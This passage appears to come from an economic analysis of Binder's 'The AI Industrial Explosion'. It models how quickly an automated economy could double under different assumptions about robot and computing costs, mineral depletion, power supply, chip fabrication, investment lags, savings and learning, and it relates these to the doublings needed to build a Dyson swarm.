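The US result is typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and the UK, whose data are unreliable, growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, and averaged 0.54. The US rate was also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. Grouping industries hides some of the differences between them and seems to lower the calculated rate slightly. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the same effect, with tables of 71 industries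 giving 0.53 at central costs instead of 0.56.

The Von Neumann rate is the maximum growth rate for a given set of production methods, and people may choose to grow more slowly, as Vasco Grilo noted in September 2026 when reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Grilo added that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Economic theory supports the claim that such an explosion is possible. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly speed up growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

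### Dearer robots and computing

Binder's central case assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost all the time and so replaces about four people working 2,000 hours a year each. Binder also uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight AI chips can do the work of about 130 people. It costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

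Robots and computing slow growth only slightly at these prices because they are a small share of what the economy needs to make. Robot manufacturing would be 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Assuming central costs for robots and AI, instead of free labour, lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

With plants running as at present, a tenfold increase in these costs would cut the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33, which adds ten months to every doubling. The 55.5 doublings to a Dyson swarm would take 117 years instead of 69. These figures don't support Binder's claim that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. A $300,000 robot is plausible, since Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mass production would probably make them much cheaper, as it has for cars, but the projection depends on that happening.

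The estimate for computing is more uncertain than the one for robots. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, so the true requirement could be far more than ten times the central estimate. If it were a hundred times, a server would replace only 1.3 people, whose wages would total about $91,000 a year at the rate Binder assumes. Renting that server costs about $140,000 a year, so companies would keep the people. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but doesn't expect them to stay that high for long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling. That expectation is reasonable, but it relies on technical progress that the calculation otherwise leaves out.

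### Metals, oil and electricity

Fast growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. Halving the ore grade, the percentage of metal in the rock, roughly doubles the capital needed to produce a tonne of metal, because miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock.

Of the metals that industry uses in bulk, copper constrains growth the most. According to Binder, typical copper ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. If the economy doubled, the grade of newly mined ore would fall to about 0.37%, and each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining capital as today. If it grew tenfold, the grade would fall to about 0.15%, and each tonne would need 3.3 times as much. Iron matters more because a growing economy uses so much steel, but each tonne of it would need only 1.4 times as much capital even after tenfold growth.

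These changes hardly affect the result, because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year with plants running round the clock. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

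However, the estimates only cover an economy up to ten times the present size, which growth at these rates would reach in three or four years. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Depletion is therefore a minor problem for the first three doublings, but its effect after that is uncertain.

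Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that building another economy's worth of capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. Growing the economy to five times its present size would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, more than remain. If extracting oil and gas took five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

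The alternative is to run everything on electricity. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, and total electricity demand rises by 42%. The table gives the economy's doubling time in months if a single technology supplies all the power and plants run round the clock.

| Power supply | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
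|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 months | 18 months | 17 months |
| Wind | 15 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 17 months | 17 months | 16 months |

With reliable electricity from nuclear plants or from solar panels and batteries, the economy would double in about 16 to 22 months, compared with 10.5 months in the fossil-fuel case. The solar estimate may be optimistic because it assumes four hours of battery storage, which can't supply factories through the night. A mixed grid would need less storage than one using only solar, but Binder does not model one in detail. Factories in constant sunlight away from Earth would avoid the slowdown from building batteries, though they would have other costs.

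A comment thread under Forethought's post discusses a related limit, the energy needed to make solar panels. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. If all the electricity went into making more panels, the supply could grow at a rate of 1 a year and double in eight months. To grow at 0.45 a year, Binder's rate for solar with batteries at 2030 costs, an all-solar economy would have to use 45% of its electricity to make new panels, leaving 55% for everything else. Binder's calculation treats panels as average electronics, which may understate the energy needed to purify their silicon, so an all-solar economy might grow more slowly than the rate in the table.

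### Are advanced chips a hidden bottleneck?

Robots and AI workers need advanced chips, and the factories that make these chips expand slowly. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, describes the obstacles. A leading plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. To print the finest features, it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost about $300 million each. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes them, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Engineers then usually spend one or two years running test batches to reduce the number of defective chips, and a single batch can take months.

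The engineer expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14% a year without a breakthrough in AI. If AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and control capable humanoid robots, the forecast would rise only to 17 or 18% a year over the next two or three years. Robots add little because machines already do almost everything in a modern chip plant except maintenance and repairs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* likewise finds that expanding chip fabrication takes several years.

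Growth of 18% a year means doubling about every four years. If every new robot and AI worker needed a fixed amount of advanced computing, the whole economy would eventually slow to that pace, and the 55.5 doublings needed to build a Dyson swarm would take about 230 years.

Binder replied to this kind of objection (djbinder comment), arguing that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that if chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. Binder also distinguished how fast today's economy could expand from how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries. The objection is much stronger against the first. But Binder had not studied chips in detail, and conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables.

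Chips could still slow growth even though they are a small share of costs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel compared a gigawatt data centre, which costs about $50 billion, with the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips, which cost about $1.2 billion. The machines cost only 2.4% as much as the data centre, but its advanced chips can't be made without them. An input-output table shows how much an industry spends on a machine, but it doesn't show that only one company, ASML, knows how to make it. Binder's tables also describe American production, while ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, so the calculation has to assume that American methods for making similar equipment would work.

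The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* addresses the delays more directly by giving each industry its own construction and production times. It assumes that AI would shorten these times considerably. For example, processing a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, would take about 30 days instead of today's 90. With these shorter times, the economy grows at a rate of 0.68 a year, so delays of that length don't prevent fast growth if industry can have enough work under way at once. But the speed-up is an assumption, and the calculation does not test whether ASML's specialised suppliers could expand that quickly.

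Chips could plausibly delay the first few doublings. They are less likely to hold growth to 18% a year for decades, because the engineer forecast only two or three years ahead and called the central figure a guess. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise production of EUV machines from about 65 a year to more than 200 within two years. Robot makers could also use older chips that don't need EUV machines. If this made computing ten times more expensive, the growth rate would fall no further than in Binder's case where both robots and computing cost ten times as much.

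### What the average means for rockets and satellites

The table applies Binder's main results to the 55.5 doublings needed for a Dyson swarm.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | 55.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants running round the clock | 0.79 | 11 months | 49 years |
| Plants running as at present | 0.56 | 15 months | 69 years |
| Round the clock, nuclear power at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months | 77 years |
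| Round the clock, solar and batteries at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months | 85 years |
| Round the clock, solar and batteries at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months | 104 years |
| As at present, robots and computing ten times dearer | 0.33 | 25 months | 117 years |

The time to a Dyson swarm varies by a factor of 2.4. All these growth rates describe an entire economy, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a rocket factory could copy itself. The official data on equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 detailed industries the average for its group. Rocket makers therefore get the same capital per dollar of output as companies that build aircraft, ships and trains, and satellite makers get the average for electronics. If rockets need unusually expensive test stands, or satellites unusually expensive clean rooms, the calculation does not reflect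 the difference.

The fastest-growing economy would also build almost no rockets, because rockets do not help make steel or machine tools. Like consumer goods, they slow growth on Earth by using metal and factory time that could have gone into making machines. An economy that spent a tenth of its output on rockets would fall short of these growth rates until industry in space began to produce machines.

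The economy-wide rate is still a useful long-run limit, because space industry can grow faster only while it takes a growing share of its suppliers' output. ESA attributes €75 billion to spacecraft manufacturing and launch in 2025, which is less than 0.1% of world output. Raising that share from 0.1% to 10% would give space industry a one-time gain of 6.6 doublings on top of those of the whole economy.

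If the economy also grew tenfold, which is as far as Binder's estimates of mineral depletion extend, space industry would double another 3.3 times. That makes about ten doublings in total, enough to raise launches from 3,194 tonnes a year to roughly three million. The other 45 doublings would need an industry far larger than any the tables describe. Most of it would have to be away from Earth, without the air, water, roads and rich ores that American factories used in 2017.

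## How long the switch to fast growth takes

Today's economy would have to change its mix of industries before it could reach the growth rates Binder calculates, so its first doubling would take longer than any later one.

### A simple model of the first doubling

Suppose investors build an automated industry alongside the existing economy. Let K be the value of its factories and robots, which reinvest everything they make and so grow at the Von Neumann rate λ. Let Y be the existing economy's yearly output, treated as constant, and let s be the share of Y that investors send to the new industry as steel, machines and buildings. Then

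dK/dt = λK + sY

The first term is what the automated industry builds for itself, and the second is what it receives from outside. If K starts at zero, then after t years

K = (sY/λ) × (e^(λt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated industry makes as much as the existing economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs κ dollars of capital, this happens when K reaches κY, after

T = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λκ/s)

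About 13% of US GDP goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. Most of the rest is consumer goods and services that an automated industry couldn't use, so 13% is a rough upper limit on s. The table gives the time to the first doubling if κ is 3.

| Share of output diverted (s) | λ = 0.6 a year | λ = 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 5% | 6.0 years | 9.8 years |
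| 1% | 8.7 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 23 years |

Binder gets similar answers, about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the first doubling by only eight years, because s is inside the logarithm. Even a fairly small group of investors could therefore start an industrial explosion if nobody stopped them.

The automated industry contributes little at first. With 13% of output diverted and λ at 0.6, it makes only 6% as much as the existing economy after one year. Total output first doubles after 4.5 years, when the automated industry makes half of it. The second doubling takes only 1.7 years and the third takes 1.4, and later ones approach the steady doubling time of just under 1.2 years.

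### Why power supply doubles last

The simple model treats all capital as interchangeable, but a bakery can't make machine tools. Binder also modelled the switch to fast growth with 71 separate industries, starting from their 2017 output. In this model, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and what to build next, while keeping household consumption and foreign trade at their present levels.

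The planner's final goal makes little difference to the early years. According to the turnpike theorem, the quickest way to produce a very large amount of anything is to first shift to the fastest-growing mix of industries, keep that mix for most of the time, and switch to the desired product near the end.

Since industries grow at different rates, Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how many years each doubling would take if new capital went into use immediately.

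| Assumptions | First doubling | Second | Third | Steady doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as at present | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at central costs, plants running as at present | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| The same costs, plants running round the clock | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

In the second case, the first three doublings take 7.7 years, compared with 3.9 years at the steady rate, so the slow start adds 3.8 years. If plants run round the clock, it adds two years.

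Machinery and metals would double within months. Machinery is such a small share of output now that doubling it takes few of the economy's resources, and the new machinery factories can then help build more. Electricity would take longer because it is already a large industry, most of its output already has users, and power plants need a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

These dates assume roughly today's mix of fuels. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each automated industry would take to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers use. Electricity generation would take about 30 days with present power plants but 1.6 years with solar panels. An economy that built only solar power would probably take longer to double for the first time than the table suggests.

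Converting old buildings and equipment, as wartime governments did with car factories, would save at most a few months in Binder's model. Most existing capital is used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing.

### How much people save

The 2.4-year estimate assumes that households consume no more than they do now while output grows rapidly. The share of output invested would have to pass 60% by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long.

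If people invested at most half of output, electricity would still double in 2.6 years with plants running round the clock. With a 30% cap it would take 3.8 years, and with a 20% cap just under six. Investing more than about 70% would not speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods couldn't expand fast enough to use the money.

Low savings also slow every later doubling. With investment at 30%, the second doubling takes 2.8 years instead of 1.4. For a Dyson swarm, the slower later doublings matter far more than the delay to the first.

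Economists often estimate savings with the Ramsey model, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. In its simplest form, the growth rate they choose is

g = (λ − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, which would be higher if they feared a war or other catastrophe, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If λ is 0.59, ρ is 0.1 and η is 1.5, growth falls to about 0.33 a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure of 0.32. At that rate, the economy doubles every 2.2 years, and the 55.5 doublings to a Dyson swarm take 120 years instead of 65.

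There are two good reasons to doubt that estimate. Economists measured η in economies growing by a few percent a year, so it may not describe how people would behave if output doubled every year or two. Competition could also push savings higher. If two countries started with equal output and could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, after two years a country that reinvested everything would have more than twice the output of one that reinvested half. Governments that feared their rivals would therefore have a strong reason to keep investing.

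### How lags slow growth

The figures so far assume that machines start producing as soon as someone pays for them. In practice, there is a lag between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce.

Suppose each dollar of capital makes a dollars of new capital per year, nothing wears out, and everything produced starts work τ years later. The capital added today then comes from what the economy made τ years ago, when it was smaller:

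dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

If K grows at a steady rate λ, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−λτ) at that time, so

λ = a × e^(−λτ)

If a is 1 per year and there is no lag, λ is also 1 and capital doubles every 8.3 months. With a one-year lag, λ falls to 0.57, the solution to λ = e^(−λ), and capital doubles every 14.7 months. At those rates, the 55.5 doublings would take 38 years without the lag and 68 years with it.

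The next table gives doubling times for much more productive capital.

| Capital made per dollar of capital each year (a) | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 8.3 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| $10 | 25 days | 3.1 months | 4.8 months |
| $100 | 2.5 days | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |

Making capital a hundred times as productive shortens the doubling time a hundredfold if there is no lag, but only sixfold if there is a one-year lag. When the product of capital productivity a and the lag τ is large, the growth rate λ is roughly ln(aτ)/τ, so it depends mostly on the lag and rises only logarithmically with productivity. Binder's design for fast-growing solar power shows the same effect. In one version, cutting the time panels take to generate the energy used to make them to about a quarter raises the growth rate only 2.5-fold once lags are included.

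With present-day methods, productivity still matters most. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a half-year lag on all capital lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. The one-line equation gives 0.59, so it approximates the whole-economy calculation well.

A factory that takes a year to build has an effective lag of about six months between spending and production. Builders pour the foundations a year before opening but install the last machines just before it, so the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, an effective lag of about three months, but most factories take one to two years to build.

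The table below shows the combined effect of lags and limits on investment, for plants running round the clock. Each entry gives the years for electricity's first doubling and then for its second.

| Most of output that people invest | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
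| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by about a year and a half, because the economy has to build in several rounds, each of which must wait for the one before. New steelworks supply new machine works, which then equip new power plants. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling, which seems reasonable if robots can already do all the work at the start of that period.

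### Backlogs, permits and late starts

The wait for a new machine is often much longer than the time it takes to make. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives lead times of two to four years for large power transformers, but Binder estimates that a factory needs only about three months to make one. The order spends the rest of the lead time in a queue.

Only the three months belong in the lag equation. The queue exists because there are too few transformer factories, and Binder's model already limits each industry to what its factories can produce. Adding the queue as a lag would count the same shortage twice.

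However, the 71-industry model could miss shortages of particular products. It groups transformers with household appliances and other electrical equipment, as if a factory for one could make the others. If transformers were much harder to scale up than the average product in their group, the first doubling of electricity would take longer than the model predicts.

Permits cause a different kind of delay. Knowledge Problem reports that high-voltage transmission lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, including route planning, environmental review and lawsuits. Applying for a permit uses very little steel or machinery, so developers can apply years ahead once growth is under way. They can do this for the first wave of construction only if they anticipate it. Long approvals could therefore delay the first doubling by years but slow later ones much less.

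The count of years also starts only when automation works and investors are ready to pay for it. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. Part of the switch could be complete by the time the count starts, because companies are already building data centres, power plants and robot factories, which move the economy closer to the mix that fast growth needs.

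### How far space industry could outgrow the economy

Space industry can outgrow the economy only while its share of steel, machines and factory space is rising. If space hardware doubles twice a year while the economy doubles once every four years, the industry's share of output doubles 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 times a year. At that rate, raising its share 32-fold, or five doublings, would take 5 / 1.75 ≈ 2.9 years.

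The number of doublings available depends on the industry's present share of world manufacturing. The table uses a figure of roughly $16 trillion a year for value added in world manufacturing. A 10% error in that figure would change the results by less than 0.2 doublings.

| Measure of the space industry | Yearly value | Share of world manufacturing | Doublings to a 10% share | Doublings to a 50% share |
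|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite making and launch | $32 billion | 0.2% | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| All spacecraft manufacturing and launch | $85 billion | 0.5% | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Whole space economy | $686 billion | 4.3% | 1.2 | 3.5 |

The first row is the sum of $20 billion of satellite manufacturing in 2024 (Ex Terra, *Historic Number of Launches Powers Commercial Satellite Industry Growth*, 2025) and $12.4 billion of launches in 2025 (SmallSat News, 2026). The second row is ESA's figure of €75 billion for 2025, converted to dollars, and includes government spacecraft.

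The last row, from the Space Foundation's *Global Space Economy Report* (2026), is the wrong baseline here because about $420 billion of it is satellite-navigation devices and services, such as those in phones and cars. Using it would leave out most of the space industry's room to grow.

Space hardware can therefore double about four to six times before it makes up a tenth of manufacturing. The number may be closer to four, because revenue undercounts the satellites that SpaceX builds for itself. The Satellite Industry Association (2026) found that American firms made 83% of the commercially procured satellites launched in 2025 but earned 47% of satellite manufacturing revenue.

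Hardware's share of commercial space revenue is already growing. The Space Foundation estimates that commercial satellite manufacturing revenue grew by 67% in 2025 and launch revenue by 49%, while all commercial space revenue grew by 13%. SmallSat News estimates that launch revenue grew by only 33%.

The next table compares three projections of tonnage from the start of full automation. All three assume that tonnage grows at the same rate as spending on space hardware. The slow-start projection uses Binder's estimate that electricity would double in four years and again in the next two, and then assumes a doubling every 15 months.

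| Assumptions | Yearly tonnage after 5 years | Time until yearly output equals half of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 15 months from the first day | 53,000 tonnes | 69 years |
| Slow start, constant share of the economy | 9,000 tonnes | 72 years |
| Slow start, share rising 32-fold in the first 2.9 years | 290,000 tonnes | 66 years |

After five years, the rising share makes tonnage 32 times what it would otherwise be. It brings the date for a Dyson swarm forward by only six years, because it accounts for five of the 55.5 doublings needed. The slow start offsets part of that gain by adding about three and a half years.

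Lags would also hold back space companies less than the whole economy. A company that buys its machines from other industries doesn't have to wait for its first factory to help build the second. It can order ten launch pads at once, and if each takes 18 months to build, all ten open 18 months later. As long as its suppliers can fill the orders, the lag delays the company's growth once instead of slowing every doubling.

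But space companies might not win those resources in the early years. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction work as soon as full automation becomes possible. A robot that repays its cost in six weeks would justify a very high bid for machine tools, and few satellites could pay for themselves that quickly. Space hardware's share of manufacturing might therefore fall at first, unless governments or the owners of orbital data centres outbid robot makers.

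The turnpike theorem is also a reason to wait. Someone who wanted as many spacecraft as possible in twenty years should spend most of that time building machine works and power plants, and switch to rockets near the end. Switching earlier would make sense if the first shipments could start an industry in space that made its own machines and grew at least as fast as the one on Earth.

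## How learning and redesign could shorten the doubling time

The doubling time of roughly a year assumes that automated factories keep using the production methods of 2017. Binder considers this estimate conservative because companies chose those methods for human workers at human wages. An automated economy could make robots more cheaply with experience, redesign its factories around machines, and develop new technology. Serious estimates of the resulting doubling time range from eight months to days.

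### Growth that speeds itself up

Forethought argues that if robots become twice as easy to make, the same robots and factories can make twice as many of them, so the growth rate doubles. It expects this to happen after every one to five doublings of the stock. As an equation, that is

dK/dt = λ0 × K^(1+b)

The growth rate at any time is λ0 × K^b, where λ0 is the starting growth rate and K is the stock of robots and other machines as a multiple of the starting stock. If the growth rate doubles with every n doublings of the stock, b is 1/n. If b is zero, the growth rate stays constant at λ0.

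If b is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and even an endless series of doublings fits into a limited time. The stock becomes infinite after

T = 1 / (b × λ0) = n / λ0

With an initial doubling time of one year, the initial growth rate λ0 is 0.693 per year. If the growth rate doubles every three doublings of output, then T, the time at which modeled output becomes infinite, is 3 / 0.693, or 4.3 years.

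| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Stock becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 months | 12 hours | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 10.7 months | 41 days | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 11.2 months | 3.2 months | 7.2 years |

No real stock can become infinite, so the learning formula must fail before the date when it predicts an infinite stock. In the middle case, industry would complete the 55.5 doublings to a Dyson swarm within 4.3 years, but by the end it would be doubling every 85 seconds. A forecast therefore needs a lower limit on the doubling time, which has to come from outside the formula.

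### How good the evidence for learning is

Forethought found no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper with experience, so it relies mostly on other industries.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Farming | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
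| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |

None of these figures covers space hardware. At the learning rates measured for launch and satellite buses, launch costs would halve with every 2.9 doublings of cumulative production, and satellite costs with every five to seven.

The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy are based on doublings of research spending rather than output. Applying them to robots assumes that research grows as fast as the robot stock. AI research could grow faster than the robot stock because copying software takes much less time than building robots. Learning would then be faster too.

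More seriously, a cheaper product does not necessarily help industry reproduce faster. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast the US economy could have grown at different dates if labour had been free. That rate has more than halved since 1947, even though American industry gained seventy years of experience. Companies used what they learned mainly to replace workers with machines, so each unit of output came to need more capital. Automated companies would have good reason to save capital instead, and might learn to do so quickly, but past cost curves don't measure how quickly.

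The result also depends on which stock is used to measure learning. Forethought starts from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever built and estimates that Earth could power 10^14 of them, a billionfold increase. This assumes that the robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet and need 100 watts each. But steel, electricity and machine tools are already large industries, so they have far fewer doublings left. The same sunlight would supply 10,000 terawatts, only 9.1 doublings from the 18 terawatts the world uses now. The table shows the doubling time at the end of each expansion if it starts at one year.

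| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Growth from 100,000 humanoids | Growth from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 | Less than a second | 16 hours |

Forethought acknowledges that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth. In that case, the right-hand column is a better guide, because the number of robots can grow only as fast as the industries that supply them.

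### Redesigning production with known methods

Binder estimates that an automated economy could double every four to eight months using only methods that companies use now or have used before. The table shows how the estimate builds up. All the rates include construction and production delays, and assume that AI has shortened those delays and that plants run round the clock.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | 55.5 doublings |
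|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months | 57 years |
| Without the capital and services that only human workers need | 0.88 | 9 months | 44 years |
| The same, with the most comparable older methods | 1.12 | 7 months | 34 years |
| Without human needs, with better management, short-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months | 27–30 years |
| Without human needs, with better management, short-lived equipment and all comparable older methods | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months | 21–23 years |

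Binder is most confident about the first change, which is to remove what industry needs only because it employs people. An automated mine can do without lunches, payroll software and driver's cabs, for example, but most of the savings come from offices and other commercial buildings. This change raises the growth rate by 0.20 a year.

Better management would do little to shorten the doubling time. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Part of that difference reflects location, pricing and measurement error, so Binder assumes that AI could raise the average plant's output by only about 12%. Half of this gain comes from saving labour, which is already cheap in an automated economy.

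Short-lived equipment could matter more. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $80 and lasts ten. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable machine costs $6.40 a year and the flimsy one $10.20. In an economy that doubles every year, the equivalent interest rate is about 70%, and the annual costs become $70 and $56, making the flimsy one cheaper. Building everything as cheaply as engineering allows would raise the 2017 rate from 0.68 to a little under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings. But the limits on how cheaply each type of equipment can be built are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements.

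Cheap labour would also change how companies produce things. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of present wages, so many industries could use far more labour and much less machinery. Economists have measured this kind of substitution only for small changes in wages, and Binder warns against taking the resulting numbers too seriously.

Older production methods provide more direct evidence. Per tonne of steel, a 1947 mill used more workers but less capital than a modern one. Binder combined US input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and used a computer to find the cheapest method for each of 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare. The comparison is most reliable for goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes of aluminium or kilowatt-hours of electricity. For most machinery it relies on inflation-adjusted sales, which may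 miss changes in quality.

The better-supported changes therefore give a doubling time of seven to nine months. An estimate of four or five months also depends on short-lived equipment and the less certain historical comparisons. Rockets would probably benefit less than most products. Binder finds little room for cheaper, shorter-lived aircraft, and rocket makers have already removed most of the weight they safely can.

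### Smaller machines

Miniature machinery could shorten the doubling time further. Carl Feynman (2024), in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes an automated workshop about a metre across, with robot arms and machine tools one-fifth the normal size. Feynman estimates that a machinist would take about a year to build all the equipment in an ordinary machine shop. A tool moving at its usual speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in a fifth of the time. Robots that never rest are four times as fast again, but Feynman assumes they are clumsy and take twice as long over each job:

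1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

Small workshops copy themselves fastest, so Feynman would multiply them first and build full-sized machines only at the end.

The five-week estimate leaves out the parts that are hardest to make. Even if the workshops made their own steel, each copy would need about a kilogram of electronics, wire, grinding wheels and other supplies from outside. A billion workshops would need a million tonnes of these supplies, and suppliers would have to double their output every five weeks to keep up. One reader replied to Feynman that these parts take much more of the total effort than their weight suggests. This is a strong objection, because the five-week doubling time applies only to the metal workshop and not to the industry that supplies its chips.

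There is some evidence that smaller things copy themselves faster, though perhaps by less than Feynman assumes. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species with nine real or proposed artificial systems and fitted the trend

replication time in seconds = 1.78 × 10^7 × (mass in kg)^(1/4)

A machine made five times smaller in every dimension is 125 times lighter, so on this trend it would replicate 3.3 times faster rather than five times faster. A 50 kg machine, the weight of Feynman's workshop, would take about 18 months to replicate. The trend is only a rough guide, since it gives ten years for a 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA studied, while the designers expected one year. Freitas and Merkle note that replication time also depends on how complex a machine is and how many of its parts arrive ready-made.

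### A solar grid that repays its energy in ten days

The time that solar panels take to repay the energy used to make them, now about a year, limits how fast an all-solar economy can grow:

λ ≤ 1 / energy payback time

Panels take that long mainly because they contain a lot of material that lets them survive outdoors for decades. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films weighing 100 grams per square metre, with two thin layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Robots would unroll the film and staple it to the ground.

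A square metre of this film takes 4.08 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it takes 0.10 MJ per watt. Sending the power 1,000 km and storing some for the night raises the total to 0.90 MJ per watt.

| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered |
|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 0.15 MJ |
| Cables, converters and pylons | 0.57 MJ |
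| Batteries | 0.17 MJ |
| Total | 0.90 MJ |

One watt supplies 0.0864 MJ a day, so the payback time is 0.90 / 0.0864 = 10.4 days.

The factories that make the system need energy too. A slow-growing economy can spread that energy over decades of production, but in a fast-growing one most factories are new and have produced little. For example, building an aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy as goes into making 16 days' worth of its aluminium. Binder adds up similar figures for 36 processes and finds that, if λ is the growth rate per day, the payback time in days becomes

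10.4 + 154 × λ

At the maximum growth rate, λ equals 1 divided by this payback time, so

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

The resulting growth rate is 0.054 a day, which means a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. If factories needed as much capital as they do now, the doubling time would be 32 days, not counting those delays.

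The design relies on unproven parts. Manufacturers don't yet make this type of perovskite cell on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today's energy use, so the economy would need iodine from seawater and probably a panel without caesium. But the result doesn't depend on any single component. If every step took three times as much energy as Binder estimates, the doubling time would still be 29 days before adding delays.

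### Why cheap energy is not enough

The 16 days apply to the energy supply, and the rest of the economy might not keep up. Binder tested this by making energy free in the input-output tables, leaving out delays and the things that only human workers need. The growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5. With energy free, industries such as steel and machine tools limit growth.

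Machine-tool makers could produce enough machine tools in 29 days to replace the ones their own production relies on, and steelworks could do the same with steel in 18 days. These figures count only each industry's use of its own product. An economy has to expand all its industries together, and each needs many other products.

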